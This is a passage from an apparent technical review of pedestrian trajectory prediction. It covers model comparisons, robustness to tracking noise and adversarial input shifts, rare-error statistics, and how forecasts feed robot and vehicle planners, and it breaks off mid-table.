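Recent papers mostly use Social GAN as a baseline. *Intention-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) and *Intention Enhanced Diffusion Model for Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) both compare their models with it. The second reports the lowest average ADE in its comparison, up to 8% below GroupNet's. Researchers also still use variational models. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* adds a variational part to Social-STGCNN and finds moderate gains on ETH and UCY, with more consistent accuracy at the end of the path. In related work, Yan,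 Ding and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training for a transformer-based model that generates crowds.

One reason for the shift is that adversarial models are hard to train. *Efficient Virtuoso* (2025), a paper on planning for vehicles, mentions their instability and presents diffusion as the stable alternative. Kothari and Alahi likewise blame unstable training for Social GAN's collapse to one outcome in the Forking Paths scene.

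Adversarial models are faster because the generator produces a path without repeated refinement, while a diffusion model has to run its network several times. *Intention-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* trains its model with 100 noise levels and moves 20 levels at a time when forecasting, but still describes the repeated steps as computationally demanding.

A model's ADE ranking is also a poor guide to how well it avoids collisions. On the real TrajNet++ scenes, PECNet had a lower best-of-three ADE than SGANv2 (0.4 m vs. 0.5 m) but more than four times as many collisions (10.7% vs. 2.3%). Low collision rates don't require adversarial training. The version of GP-Graph built on STAR has no discriminator, and its average collision rate was 1.3%, though Bae and colleagues count collisions differently.

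### Matching the remedy to the failure

The remedies correct different mistakes, and the evidence for them varies:

| Failure | What addresses it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People walk into each other | An overlap penalty in training, or a correction by the discriminator at run time | Lower collision rates with little or no loss of accuracy |
| Friends turn different ways in the same sample | Random numbers shared within the group, or the joint loss of Weng and colleagues | Pictures for shared random numbers; lower JADE for the joint loss |
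| A walker treats a pair as two unrelated people | Merging the group into one node | Lower errors and fewer collisions, but no count of intrusions |
| The model predicts intrusions too often or too rarely | In principle, a discriminator that receives everyone's path | Pictures of one scene without a test of groups |

The overlap penalty is the simplest choice for a robot that mainly needs to avoid bumping into individuals. If the robot has to decide whether a gap between two people will stay open, shared random numbers or a joint loss matter more. Retraining on deliberately disturbed inputs can also reduce collisions, but it addresses a model's sensitivity to small changes in its inputs.

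Several of these changes can be combined in one model. GP-Graph works with existing predictors, Kothari and Alahi say their changes suit any adversarial design, and a penalty only changes the loss. But a model that treats every pair as one unit and also avoids all close contact may stop predicting that people walk between silent companions, which real pedestrians often do. Its collision rate would then fall even though its forecasts had become less realistic.

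## Testing the predictor with noisy positions and rare situations

A predictor that correctly predicts that friends will stay together in the ETH and UCY recordings may still fail on a robot. Those recordings were made by cameras looking down on the whole scene, so the model receives accurate positions for everyone. A robot has to detect people with its own sensors at about head height, so it gets some positions wrong and misses people hidden behind others. It also encounters places and people unlike those in the training data. Situations where a bad prediction could hurt someone are too rare to change an average error much.

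### How a few centimetres become half a metre

The constant-velocity rule repeats the last observed movement 12 times, so its final predicted position is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{12} = \mathbf{x}^{8} + 12\,(\mathbf{x}^{8} - \mathbf{x}^{7}) = 13\,\mathbf{x}^{8} - 12\,\mathbf{x}^{7}$$

where $\mathbf{x}^7$ and $\mathbf{x}^8$ are the last two observed positions. If the robot places a man 5 cm too far left at the last step only, the forecast ends 65 cm too far left. That can be the difference between going around two friends and walking between them. If the robot makes the same 5 cm error at both steps, the forecast is off by only 5 cm. Errors that jump from one moment to the next therefore do far more damage than errors that persist. Learned models use all eight positions and can average out some of the jumps.

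Position errors also make it harder to tell who is walking with whom. Suppose two friends walk 0.7 m apart, and the robot's sideways error for each has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If the errors are independent, the measured gap has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.2 = 0.28$ m, and about one measurement in seven puts the friends more than a metre apart. A model that groups people by distance could then treat them as strangers.

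### Tracking errors from real cameras

*EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took such errors from a real robot that moved among people indoors while overhead cameras recorded their true positions. People disappeared from the robot's view behind others, and the tracking program sometimes swapped two people's identities when they crossed. On average, 37% of a person's past positions were unusable.

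Liu and colleagues tested recent predictors on these recordings and on simulated first-person views of the ETH and UCY scenes. In the simulated views, the best earlier model, MoFlow, had a best-of-20 ADE of 0.67 m, compared with about 0.20 m when the past positions are clean. Their own model, which reconstructs the true past while it learns to forecast, reached 0.60 m. On the real robot's recordings, where the past positions were more accurate, MoFlow's error was only 0.21 m. But that score counts only the best of 20 forecasts, and with one forecast per person, MoFlow's error on the same recordings was 0.84 m.

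The test leaves out anyone with fewer than three usable positions out of eight. That excludes a person who has just stepped out from behind a pillar and may be very close to the robot.

Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) tested whether predictors estimate their own uncertainty accurately in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*. They adapted three recent models to output a region that should contain the person's actual position 95% of the time. The table shows results for a street in Oxford, filmed by a fixed camera, with positions from a real tracking program. The first figure in each cell comes from training on clean paths, and the second from training on paths with artificial tracking errors.

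| Predictor | Best-of-20 ADE | Actual positions inside the 95% region | Size of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 1.57 → 0.56 m | 25.6 → 86.2% | 0.84 → 8.03 m² |
| MART | 0.81 → 0.51 m | 83.3 → 97.5% | 10.8 → 8.8 m² |
| SingularTrajectory | 0.91 → 0.54 m | 75.0 → 95.0% | 5.6 → 7.0 m² |

VISTA was badly overconfident when trained on clean paths. Nearly three quarters of the actual positions fell outside regions that should have contained 95% of them. The new training made its regions much more reliable, but they grew from 0.84 m² to 8.03 m², equivalent to circles with radii of about 0.5 m and 1.6 m. A robot that kept out of the larger circle around every pedestrian would have little room left on a busy pavement. MART's regions became both smaller and more reliable.

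The artificial errors drift, as those of a real tracking program tend to. Each error starts from the previous one:

$$\mathbf{n}_{t+1} = \mathbf{n}_t - \theta\,\mathbf{n}_t\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\boldsymbol{\xi}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{n}_t$ is the error at step $t$, $\theta$ sets how quickly it shrinks back towards zero, $\sigma$ sets its size, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}_t$ is a fresh random number for each direction. The pattern mattered most for VISTA. Its ADE was 1.56 m without artificial errors, 0.92 m with independent ones and 0.64 m with drifting ones. (The table's 0.56 m comes from also training the model to match the forecasts of a second model that received clean paths.)

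The method was trained on the first four fifths of a video and tested on the last fifth, so these results don't show how well it works in a new place. It also doesn't handle missing positions or cases where the tracking program mistakes one person for another.

### Searching for the most harmful shifts

Tracking errors show how well a predictor works with ordinary mistakes in the observed positions. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, looked for the most harmful ones. For one person at a time, they used a program to search for small changes to the observed positions that would make each of six predictors predict a collision with someone else. No position could move by more than 0.2 m, and the threshold for a collision was also 0.2 m.

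| Predictor | Collision rate before | Collision rate after | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

The last two models used different data from the first four, so their lower rates don't show that they are more robust. Saadatnejad and colleagues point out that the best methods for locating people from camera images were off by more than 0.2 m on average, several times the size of most of these shifts. They also found that the models depended too much on the last observed position, where the harmful shifts tended to be largest. The constant-velocity rule has the same weakness.

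The search for harmful shifts matters as much as their size. When Saadatnejad and colleagues moved the positions at random instead, by about 20 cm on average, D-Pool's collision rate rose only from 7.3% to 17.6%. Sensor errors aren't chosen to do the most harm, so the 88% rate is a poor guide to how often a robot in the street would get such a forecast. It does show that inputs very close to ordinary ones can produce bad forecasts. Shifts found for one neural network also caused collisions in the other networks' forecasts, at rates of 41% to 88%, which suggests that the models share weaknesses.

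The collisions also don't prove that the models ignore other people. In one example, the search kept the neighbours' forecasts fixed and failed to cause a collision, because the model changed those forecasts in response to the shifted person.

The test covers only one kind of failure, predicted collisions between pedestrians. Saadatnejad and colleagues left group behaviour to future work, so their results don't show whether small shifts in position make a model predict that friends will separate or that a stranger will walk between them. A falsely predicted collision between two pedestrians may only make a robot brake unnecessarily. It is more dangerous if a shift makes the model predict that someone will stay out of the robot's path when they are about to walk into it.

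### Fixed rules and retraining

The hand-written social force model had a collision rate of zero on the original positions and only 0.6% to 1.3% on the shifted ones. It applies repulsion between people whatever the input, whereas a network has to learn avoidance from examples. However, the comparison favours the social force model, because the shifts were chosen to make the networks fail and there was no similar search for shifts that would make the social force model fail. The social force model is also less accurate than the networks on ordinary walks.

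Saadatnejad and colleagues then trained D-Pool further on a mixture of the original data and harmful examples, with shifts of up to 3 cm:

| Version of D-Pool | ADE | Collision rate, original positions | Collision rate, shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 m | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| Further trained on random shifts | 0.57 m | 7.5% | 36.1% |
| Further trained on harmful shifts | 0.60 m | 6.5% | 14.7% |

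Training on the harmful examples cut the collision rate under attack by 60% and slightly reduced collisions on ordinary input, but it raised ADE by 3 cm. Training on random shifts made almost no difference. But in the Oxford test, training on artificial tracking errors helped a lot with real ones, so the right training data depends on which errors the robot will meet.

### Are newer models more robust?

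Later studies don't repeat the collision search on current models, so they don't show whether the 59% to 90% range would now be lower. They do show that a more accurate model isn't necessarily more robust.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, tried to limit the damage that any small shift could do, including one that nobody has thought of. Their method adds random noise to a person's past 100 times, makes a forecast for each copy, and takes the median of the 100 values for each predicted coordinate. For any shift with a total size of up to $R$, the median then stays between two values:

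$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)} \;\le\; \text{median after the shift} \;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}$$

Here $q_p$ is the value that a share $p$ of the original forecasts fall below, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a number. With $R = 0.1$ m and $\sigma = 0.2$ m, the two shares are 31% and 69%. If we sort the 100 forecasts from left to right, no allowed shift can move the median outside the range from roughly the 31st to the 69th. The total allowed shift of 0.1 m is small, equivalent to about 3 cm at each of nine observed positions.

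Bahari and colleagues compared D-Pool with two newer models, AutoBot and EqMotion. Without noise, the three had FDEs of 1.12 to 1.14 m for a single forecast. With the method in place, the guaranteed upper limit on the FDE was 2.00 m for D-Pool, 2.05 m for AutoBot and 2.07 m for EqMotion. EqMotion was the most accurate of the three and had the highest limit, although the differences are small. The actual errors may be lower than these limits.

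In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of guarantee to all of a model's samples. For one pedestrian in the Hotel set, they asked whether every forecast would keep an ADE below 2 m after a small shift. They could guarantee this for Trajectron++ and for MID, a diffusion model, but not for AgentFormer or MemoNet. Failing this test doesn't make a model unsafe, because the test penalises variety. A model that rightly predicts both a left and a right turn will always have some samples far from the path the person took. The 2 m limit is also lenient, since a robot could easily hit someone who is 2 m from the predicted position. Both studies' checks on multiple samples require the person's actual future path, so they work on recordings but not on a robot in the street.

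Tests with vehicles show that a more accurate predictor can be much less robust. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) compared Trajectron++ with another model, ADAPT, on recordings of German roundabouts. On the original data, Trajectron++ had an ADE of 0.12 m, against 0.54 m for ADAPT. An attack that searched for harmful shifts of up to 0.25 m raised Trajectron++'s error to 4.99 m, but ADAPT's to only 0.66 m. Training Trajectron++ on noisy inputs and averaging its forecasts over 20 noisy copies reduced its error under attack to 0.49 m, but raised its error on the original data to 0.38 m. *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing predictors, also found ADAPT much less sensitive than three other models.

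Ordinary sensor noise is a milder test, and current models for road traffic handle it fairly well. Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, found five transformer models relatively robust to the errors of a vehicle's own sensors. The models' prediction errors grew up to sixfold when other vehicles relayed the positions, because an error in a relaying vehicle's own location shifts every position it reports. Retraining on noisy data kept the increase below 1.5 times, while smoothing the inputs with a standard filter still left errors up to four times as large.

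### Counting the large errors

An average can also hide errors that have nothing to do with noise. Suppose two models each forecast 100 people at a crossing:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| FDE for 95 of the people | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |
| FDE for the other 5 | 0.5 m | 4.3 m |
| Mean FDE | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Errors above 1 m | 0 | 5 |
| People predicted to wait who step into the road | 0 | 3 |

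Model B has the same mean error but is better for 95 people out of 100. It predicts that three of the other five will stand at the kerb, but they walk into the road at 0.9 m/s and are 4.3 m from their predicted positions after 4.8 s. The remaining two wait although the model predicted that they would cross. Those errors are just as large, but they only delay a vehicle.

*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* counts large prediction errors at a junction in Aachen. The models forecast 2.4 s ahead, and the test has 59,095 cases. A plain LSTM had a mean FDE of 0.55 m, but 7,521 of its forecasts (13%) ended more than 1 m from the person's actual position.

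The researchers then gave errors above 1 m in either direction 20% more weight in training. The mean ADE fell by 10%, but the number of cases with an ADE above 1 m fell by 35%, from 247 to 161. Another version also received the time until a collision with each nearby vehicle and the location of crossing areas. It had 107 cases with an ADE above 1 m, but still had 5,655 with an FDE above 1 m.

The researchers chose the 1 m limit, and it doesn't separate safe forecasts from dangerous ones. The cases also overlap heavily, because a new one starts every 0.2 s of the same walk. The test used a fifth of the usable tracks from the junction's 2,099 recorded pedestrians, so the 59,095 cases come from at most about 420 people. One person who turns back unexpectedly can produce a series of large errors.

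Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. If a model makes a dangerous error with probability $p$ in each encounter and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no such errors in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Even a perfect record on all 1,536 pedestrians whom Gupta and colleagues counted in ETH and UCY would be consistent with a dangerous error for about one person in 500. At that rate, a robot that passes 1,000 people a day could make about two dangerous errors daily.

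### New places and bad weather

The leave-one-out test on ETH and UCY evaluates a model on a new scene, but all five scenes come from two collections with the same time step. Changing the time step alone can cause large errors. A woman walking at 1.2 m/s moves 0.48 m in 0.4 s, but only 0.12 m in 0.1 s. Given positions every 0.1 s, a model trained on the longer step would treat her as barely moving. In *OmniTraj*, Gao, Luan and colleagues (2025) found that giving the model the frame rate reduced its error by more than 70% in difficult cases of this kind. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) compares 24 datasets, but had to convert them all to ten positions per second and shorten the forecast to 3 s.

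A new place also has different obstacles. Rosin, Rahman and Vascon (2025) show in *ECAM* that recent models predict paths through obstacles in scenes left out of training, even when given a map. They added a penalty for every sample that hits an obstacle, and trained the model to distinguish a person's real future positions from points near obstacles. This cut the share of such paths by 40% to 50% in the models they tested, so at least half remained.

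Weather can affect both the sensors and the pedestrians. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Hazy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Physical Priors and Graph-Mamba*, argue that people walk more slowly and in tighter groups in haze. They made a hazy version of the ETH and UCY datasets. When visibility was under 30 m, their model, which estimates how thick the haze is, had an ADE 37% lower than earlier models. This shows that a model can make better use of poor images, but it is weaker evidence about how groups move in haze, because the people in the original recordings were not walking in haze.

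### Children, wheelchair users and others the average hides

A model may also make poor predictions for particular kinds of people. In Osaka, Zanlungo and colleagues found that children speed up suddenly and wander, so the last 3.2 s of movement are less useful for predicting a child's path than an adult's. A person in an ordinary wheelchair needs a wider gap and can't move sideways to let someone pass without turning first. The Aachen study cites earlier evidence that age and fear of falling affect how people behave at crossings, but its model has no information about age or disability, and the study leaves both to future work.

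Such differences, like encounters with groups, barely affect average scores. If 1% of the people in a test use wheelchairs and the model's FDE is 1.5 m for them and 0.5 m for everyone else, the overall FDE is 0.51 m.

Data cleaning can make the problem worse. To remove tracking errors, Liu and colleagues treat a past position as unusable if it implies a speed of 2 m/s or more. This limit suits adults walking indoors, but a child running at 3 m/s would exceed it at every step and be excluded from the test.

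Researchers therefore need to collect encounters with these groups on purpose and report them separately. By the same rule as before, showing with 95% confidence that a model makes dangerous errors with fewer than 1% of wheelchair users would take about 300 independent encounters with them without a dangerous error.

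## Using forecasts to steer a robot or vehicle

A forecast error is dangerous only if it makes a robot or vehicle do the wrong thing. An error of 0.8 m can cause a collision, while an error of 2 m can be harmless. Even a correct forecast doesn't determine whether a robot should drive between two friends.

### From a forecast to a movement

Planners usually work in a loop, which they repeat several times a second:

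1. Take everyone's latest positions and make a new forecast.
2. Generate candidate paths for the machine.
3. Add up the costs of each path, such as the distance left to the goal and how close the path comes to people.
4. Start moving along the cheapest path, then go back to step 1.

Engineers call this model predictive control. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023), a robot compared ten directions ten times a second. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 candidate paths. Repeating the loop lets the machine respond when people react to it. If a robot moves to one side and an oncoming man slows down, the next forecast starts from his new speed.

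A planner can treat predicted positions as areas the machine must not enter, or it can apply a penalty that grows as the machine gets closer to them. *Group-based Motion Prediction for Navigation in Crowded Environments* (Wang, Mavrogiannis and Steinfeld, 2021) uses the penalty $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the distance in metres to the edge of the nearest group. The penalty is 0.14 at 2 m, 0.37 at 1 m and 1 at the edge. Inside the group $D$ is negative, so the penalty keeps rising and reaches 1.65 half a metre past the edge.

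If the predictor produces several samples, the planner can average each path's penalty over them. Suppose driving straight through a gap has a penalty of 0 if the gap stays open and 10 if it closes, while a detour always has a penalty of 2. If the gap closes in 5 of 20 samples, the straight path's average penalty is 2.5, so the robot takes the detour. If it closes in 2 of 20, the average is 1 and the robot goes straight. The robot's choice therefore depends on how often each outcome appears among the samples, which the best-of-20 score does not measure.

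### A car at 30 km/h

A car at 30 km/h covers 8.33 m every second. If the brakes take effect after 0.5 s and then slow the car by 6 m/s², its stopping distance is

$$8.33 \times 0.5 + \frac{8.33^2}{2 \times 6} = 4.2 + 5.8 = 10 \text{ m}$$

Suppose a woman 20 m ahead of a car is walking towards the road at 1.2 m/s and is 2.5 m from the strip the car will drive over. The car would reach her crossing point in 2.4 s, so it has to react within 1.2 s. The planner brakes if the forecast puts her in the strip, or within 0.5 m of it, when the car gets there. In fact she will walk 0.2 m into the strip and stop to look for traffic.

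| Forecast | Error at 4.8 s | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| She stops 1.4 m inside the strip | 1.2 m | Brakes in time |
| She stops 0.2 m inside the strip, but 1 m nearer the car | 1.0 m | Brakes slightly early |
| She stops in the right place, but turns back after 3 s | 2.2 m | Brakes in time |
| She stops 0.6 m short of the strip | 0.8 m | Drives on |

The forecast with the smallest final displacement error (FDE) is the only one that puts the pedestrian in danger. The other forecasts' errors don't affect the car's decision, such as errors about what she does after the car has had to brake anyway.

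A new forecast can correct the mistake, but only if it comes early enough. She doesn't walk past the predicted stopping point until 1.6 s. If the car reacts only then, from 6.7 m away, it is still going about 23 km/h when it reaches her. A good predictor could correct the forecast sooner because she hasn't slowed down.

The planner can brake partially when the forecast is uncertain. If 5 of 20 samples show the pedestrian stepping into the road, it can slow the vehicle to 20 km/h, from which it can stop in 5.4 m, and wait for the next forecast.

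The delay includes computing time, and each extra 0.1 s adds 0.8 m to the stopping distance. The car would travel 22 m during the 2.61 s that Social LSTM needed for a forecast in 2018.

### A delivery robot and a couple

A delivery robot 0.5 m wide is driving along a pavement 2.4 m wide. A couple are walking towards it side by side, 0.6 m apart. Their midpoint is 1 m from the pavement's edge on the robot's left. Each person is 0.45 m wide, so the robot has room to pass only on its right.

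| Forecast of the couple | Room on the left | Room between them | Room on the right | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.48 m | 0.15 m | 0.88 m | Right |
| Both 0.4 m too far left | 0.08 m | 0.15 m | 1.28 m | Right |
| Both 0.4 m too far right | 0.88 m | 0.15 m | 0.48 m | Left |
| Each 0.4 m too far outward | 0.08 m | 0.95 m | 0.48 m | Between them |

The three wrong forecasts have the same FDE and JFDE. One leaves the robot's choice unchanged. Another sends the robot to the side where it doesn't fit, so it ends up face to face with one of the couple. The third sends it towards a gap between the two people that won't be there.

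At 1 m/s a small robot can stop within about a metre, so these mistakes are more likely to cause delay and annoyance than injury. The couple may also move over or go into single file when they see the robot coming, and designers have to decide how much the robot's planning should rely on that.

### The freezing robot

A robot that does not expect people to make room for it can get stuck. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, named this the freezing robot problem. In a complex enough environment, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements, even though a usable path normally exists.

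Wide forecasts are one cause. Suppose a predictor's estimate of a person's sideways velocity has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. After 4.8 s, the standard deviation of the predicted position is 1.44 m, and the range that contains the person 95% of the time is 5.6 m wide. In a corridor 4 m wide, a single pedestrian then seems to block the full width.

Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect forecasts would not be enough to steer a robot through a dense crowd. His example is a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. If the planner treats their paths as fixed, it has to send the robot around the whole row, even though the people would make room if the robot kept coming. If there is no way around, the robot freezes. In one of his cafeteria runs, the robot hit a wall while moving out of people's way.

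Trautman's solution is to predict the robot and the people together, giving a higher probability to futures in which they make room for each other. The robot then follows its own part of the joint forecast. He tested this in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, well over twice the average density of the most crowded ETH and UCY set, the robot did about as well as a human steering it remotely. A planner that made forecasts but ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A planner that only reacted to people's current positions was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

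Later researchers have mostly accepted that freezing has two causes. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes it to both overcautious forecasts and the lack of a model of cooperation. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, rely less on cooperation. Their program uses forecasts to find places where the robot would freeze or get in people's way, and steers the robot around them in advance. They report over 80% less freezing in difficult scenes. This approach requires open space to steer into, which a packed dining hall may not have.

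### When people do not make way

A robot that counts on people to cooperate can drive too aggressively. If its forecast shows people stepping aside whenever it drives straight ahead, that path seems safe and efficient. The robot then pushes through, and safety depends on whether people actually step aside.

Stratton's team measured how far people cooperate with a robot. They had 80 people work in pairs in an area 3.5 m square, building towers of blocks at small tables while a robot drove from table to table. Half took part in Michigan with a slim robot weighing 25 kg, and half in Toulouse with a bulky one weighing 227 kg. Neither robot went faster than 0.3 m/s. Each pair completed five rounds, in which the robot used the same planner but treated people differently:

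- It ignored them.
- It assumed they would stand still.
- It assumed they would keep their current velocity.
- It used the Human Scene Transformer (HST), a network trained on the Zara1 recordings.
- It used CoHAN, a program that assumes people and robots cooperate to avoid each other.

The robot did more of the avoiding than the people at both sites. The researchers scored each side's share of the avoidance, positive for moving out of the way and negative for moving into a more direct collision course. In Michigan the robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04. In Toulouse the robot averaged 0.18 and the people 0.02. As a result, CoHAN's forecasts were less accurate in Michigan, where their ADE of 1.51 m was the highest of the four methods that made forecasts. In Toulouse their ADE was 0.95 m, close to the lowest.

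This is consistent with Trautman's results, because a robot can benefit from planning for some cooperation even if people do less than their share. But CoHAN plans for both sides to contribute equally, and people with a job to do mostly left a slow robot to avoid them. Designers therefore have to measure how much people will yield for each kind of robot and place. A planner can also limit the risk by letting the robot go ahead only while it could still stop if the person kept walking.

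Simulations can hide this problem because simulated pedestrians often yield too readily. Poddar and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the simulated pedestrians followed a common avoidance rule called ORCA. A robot that didn't try to avoid anyone was safer in that test than one that followed ORCA too. Data from a robot that drives aggressively could be misleading in a similar way. People will jump aside to avoid being hit, and a model retrained on those recordings would predict even more yielding.

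### A robot is not another pedestrian

The ETH and UCY recordings contain no robots, so a model trained on them has to treat the robot as another pedestrian. Poddar's and Stratton's teams both used learned predictors this way. But people may overlook a low robot, stop to look at a strange one or keep clear of a heavy one. Stratton and colleagues suggest that people cooperated less in Michigan because the smaller robot was easier to ignore. People there often reached around it to get at their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck in front of the table they needed. The Michigan participants were also younger and from a different country, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the robot's size mattered.

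Training on recordings made by a robot isn't guaranteed to help. Stratton's team also tried a version of HST trained on JRDB, a collection recorded from a robot. In pilot tests, people rated the robot more favourably when HST had been trained on Zara1, so the main study used that version. The team reports no figures for this comparison, and recordings from a different robot may have been a poor match for theirs.

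### What people will do and what a robot should do

In Trautman's example, a robot that goes all the way around a row of people is making an unnecessary detour, because they would let it through. Wang's team count driving through such a group as a failure. Trautman and Wang's team could both predict that the people will move apart if the robot approaches, and still disagree about whether it should make them move. That depends on how urgent the robot's errand is, how long the detour would be and how much the robot would disturb them.

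Recordings of pedestrians show that people often walk between two others who aren't talking, but not whether people would accept a delivery robot doing the same. Stratton and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people apply different social norms to robots.

It is therefore safer to build manners into the planner's penalties, which change only what the robot does, than into the predictor. In practice, prediction and manners are often mixed. Poddar's planner penalizes the robot for departing from the path that the model predicts for it, to avoid surprising people, whose reactions would be hard to predict. But a robot that closely copies predicted pedestrians would also walk between couples as often as they do.

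### Does a lower ADE lead to better navigation?

Only a closed-loop test, in which the machine acts on the forecasts and people can react, can show whether a more accurate predictor is worth having. Poddar's team put Social GAN and the constant-velocity rule into the same planner on a real robot. It crossed an area of 3.6 by 4.5 m in three situations: among three people who walked normally, towards one person who walked straight ahead without avoiding it, and past one person who suddenly turned back. They ran 20 trials per predictor in the first situation and 10 in each of the others. These are the prediction errors, with ADE before FDE:

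| Predictor | Three people walking normally | One person who doesn't avoid the robot | One person who turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 / 0.64 m | 0.33 / 0.54 m | 0.46 / 0.75 m |
| Social GAN, one sample | 0.36 / 0.58 m | 0.39 / 0.64 m | 0.50 / 0.83 m |
| Social GAN, 20 samples | 0.26 / 0.39 m | 0.28 / 0.42 m | 0.35 / 0.53 m |

Social GAN with 20 samples had the lowest error throughout, but neither the robot's distance from people nor its time to the goal differed significantly between predictors. With so few trials, the test could have missed moderate differences. Participants said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with Social GAN, impressions that these two measures don't capture.

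Social GAN's lower error may also have failed to help because of how it was measured. The paper's graphs for the standard recordings and the simulation count only the closest of the 20 samples. If the table does the same, much of Social GAN's advantage comes from having 20 tries, which doesn't help a planner that averages over all the samples. With a single sample, Social GAN was less accurate than constant velocity in two of the three situations.

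In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in a driving simulator with pedestrians, cyclists and cars. They combined eight predictors with two planners and ran 50 scenarios for each predictor in each experiment. Their driving score averages safety (how often anything came within 1 m of the self-driving car), speed and smoothness. ADE on fixed recordings had no significant correlation with this score. With the more sophisticated planner, the car tended to score higher when it used predictors with larger errors, though not reliably.

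Tran's team attributes most of the mismatch to predictors changing the situations they have to predict. If a forecast makes the car brake, a pedestrian may cross, but if another forecast makes it keep going, the same pedestrian may wait. A fixed recording contains only one of these outcomes. When the team measured ADE during the simulated drives rather than on recordings, it correlated strongly with the driving score. By their calculation, this effect accounted for 77% of the mismatch with the simpler planner and 70% with the other. The result is encouraging for ADE as a measure, but it rests on eight predictors and on simulated people whose reactions may not be realistic.

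Speed of computation mattered too. The table shows driving scores with the more sophisticated planner, first in real time and then with the simulation slowed down to allow 30 times as long for computing:

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Score in real time | Score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
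| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | 0.014 s | 0.649 | 0.733 |
| HiVT, a transformer with a map | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest recorded example, with neighbours | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.677 |

The simplest rules performed best in real time. With extra computing time, the neural networks closed most of the gap, but only the plain LSTM beat constant velocity, and only slightly.

The user study by Stratton's team gives the most direct evidence about people. Lower ADE went with lower productivity for the people and for the whole team, but also with smoother movement by the people. It had no significant relation to how uncomfortable people felt or to any of the six kinds of workload they rated. The robot that ignored people visited the most tables, and its teams were more productive than those with robots using HST or CoHAN, but people found it more uncomfortable than the robot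 using HST.

Accurate forecasts are unlikely to have slowed anyone down. Instead, slow movement may have made the forecasts more accurate, since people who move slowly or stand still are easier to predict and also finish fewer towers. Stratton and colleagues explain the lack of a benefit by showing that forecasts with the same ADE can differ widely in other ways, such as how well they match a person's speed. If a forecast underestimates someone's speed, the robot may try to pass in front of them when there isn't enough time, and end up blocking them.

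None of the predictors in this study was accurate. Their average ADE ranged from 0.93 m to 1.51 m in a space only 3.5 m wide, and constant velocity beat HST at both sites. The study shows that a model's success on standard recordings may not carry over to a cramped workshop, but not what a robot could do with forecasts accurate to within 0.2 m.

The same mismatch appears when researchers use distance to judge a car's own planned path. In simulated drives described in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from drives that ended in a collision were closer to the path a human driver had taken than plans from completed drives, with median distances of 1.2 m and 2.0 m. A correction that moved the plans by only centimetres raised the driving scores of two systems by 16.5 and 9.5 points. However, distance scores are often sufficient where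 road users interact little, as on highways, according to *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes choosing the score to suit the situation.

### Robots that steer around groups

Experiments with group-aware robots show a clearer benefit, although nearly all of them are simulations. In *Learning a Group-Aware Policy for Robot Navigation*, Katyal, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained a robot by trial and error instead of giving it a forecast. The robot chooses a speed and direction from everyone's current position and velocity. During training, it earned a reward for reaching its goal and lost the same number of points for a collision as for coming within 0.6 m of the polygon around a group. It needs group labels only in training.

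They compared this robot with SARL, which takes account of individuals but not groups, and with SocialNCE, which learns from artificial examples of what to avoid. The simulations had 5 or 10 pedestrians, in one group or several. These are totals over 1,000 trials for each method, with the range of average times across the four settings:

| Method | Reached the goal | Collisions | Drove through a group | Average time |
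|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | 936 | 56 | 728 | 8.2–8.7 s |
| SocialNCE | 772 | 215 | 356 | 9.7–11.3 s |
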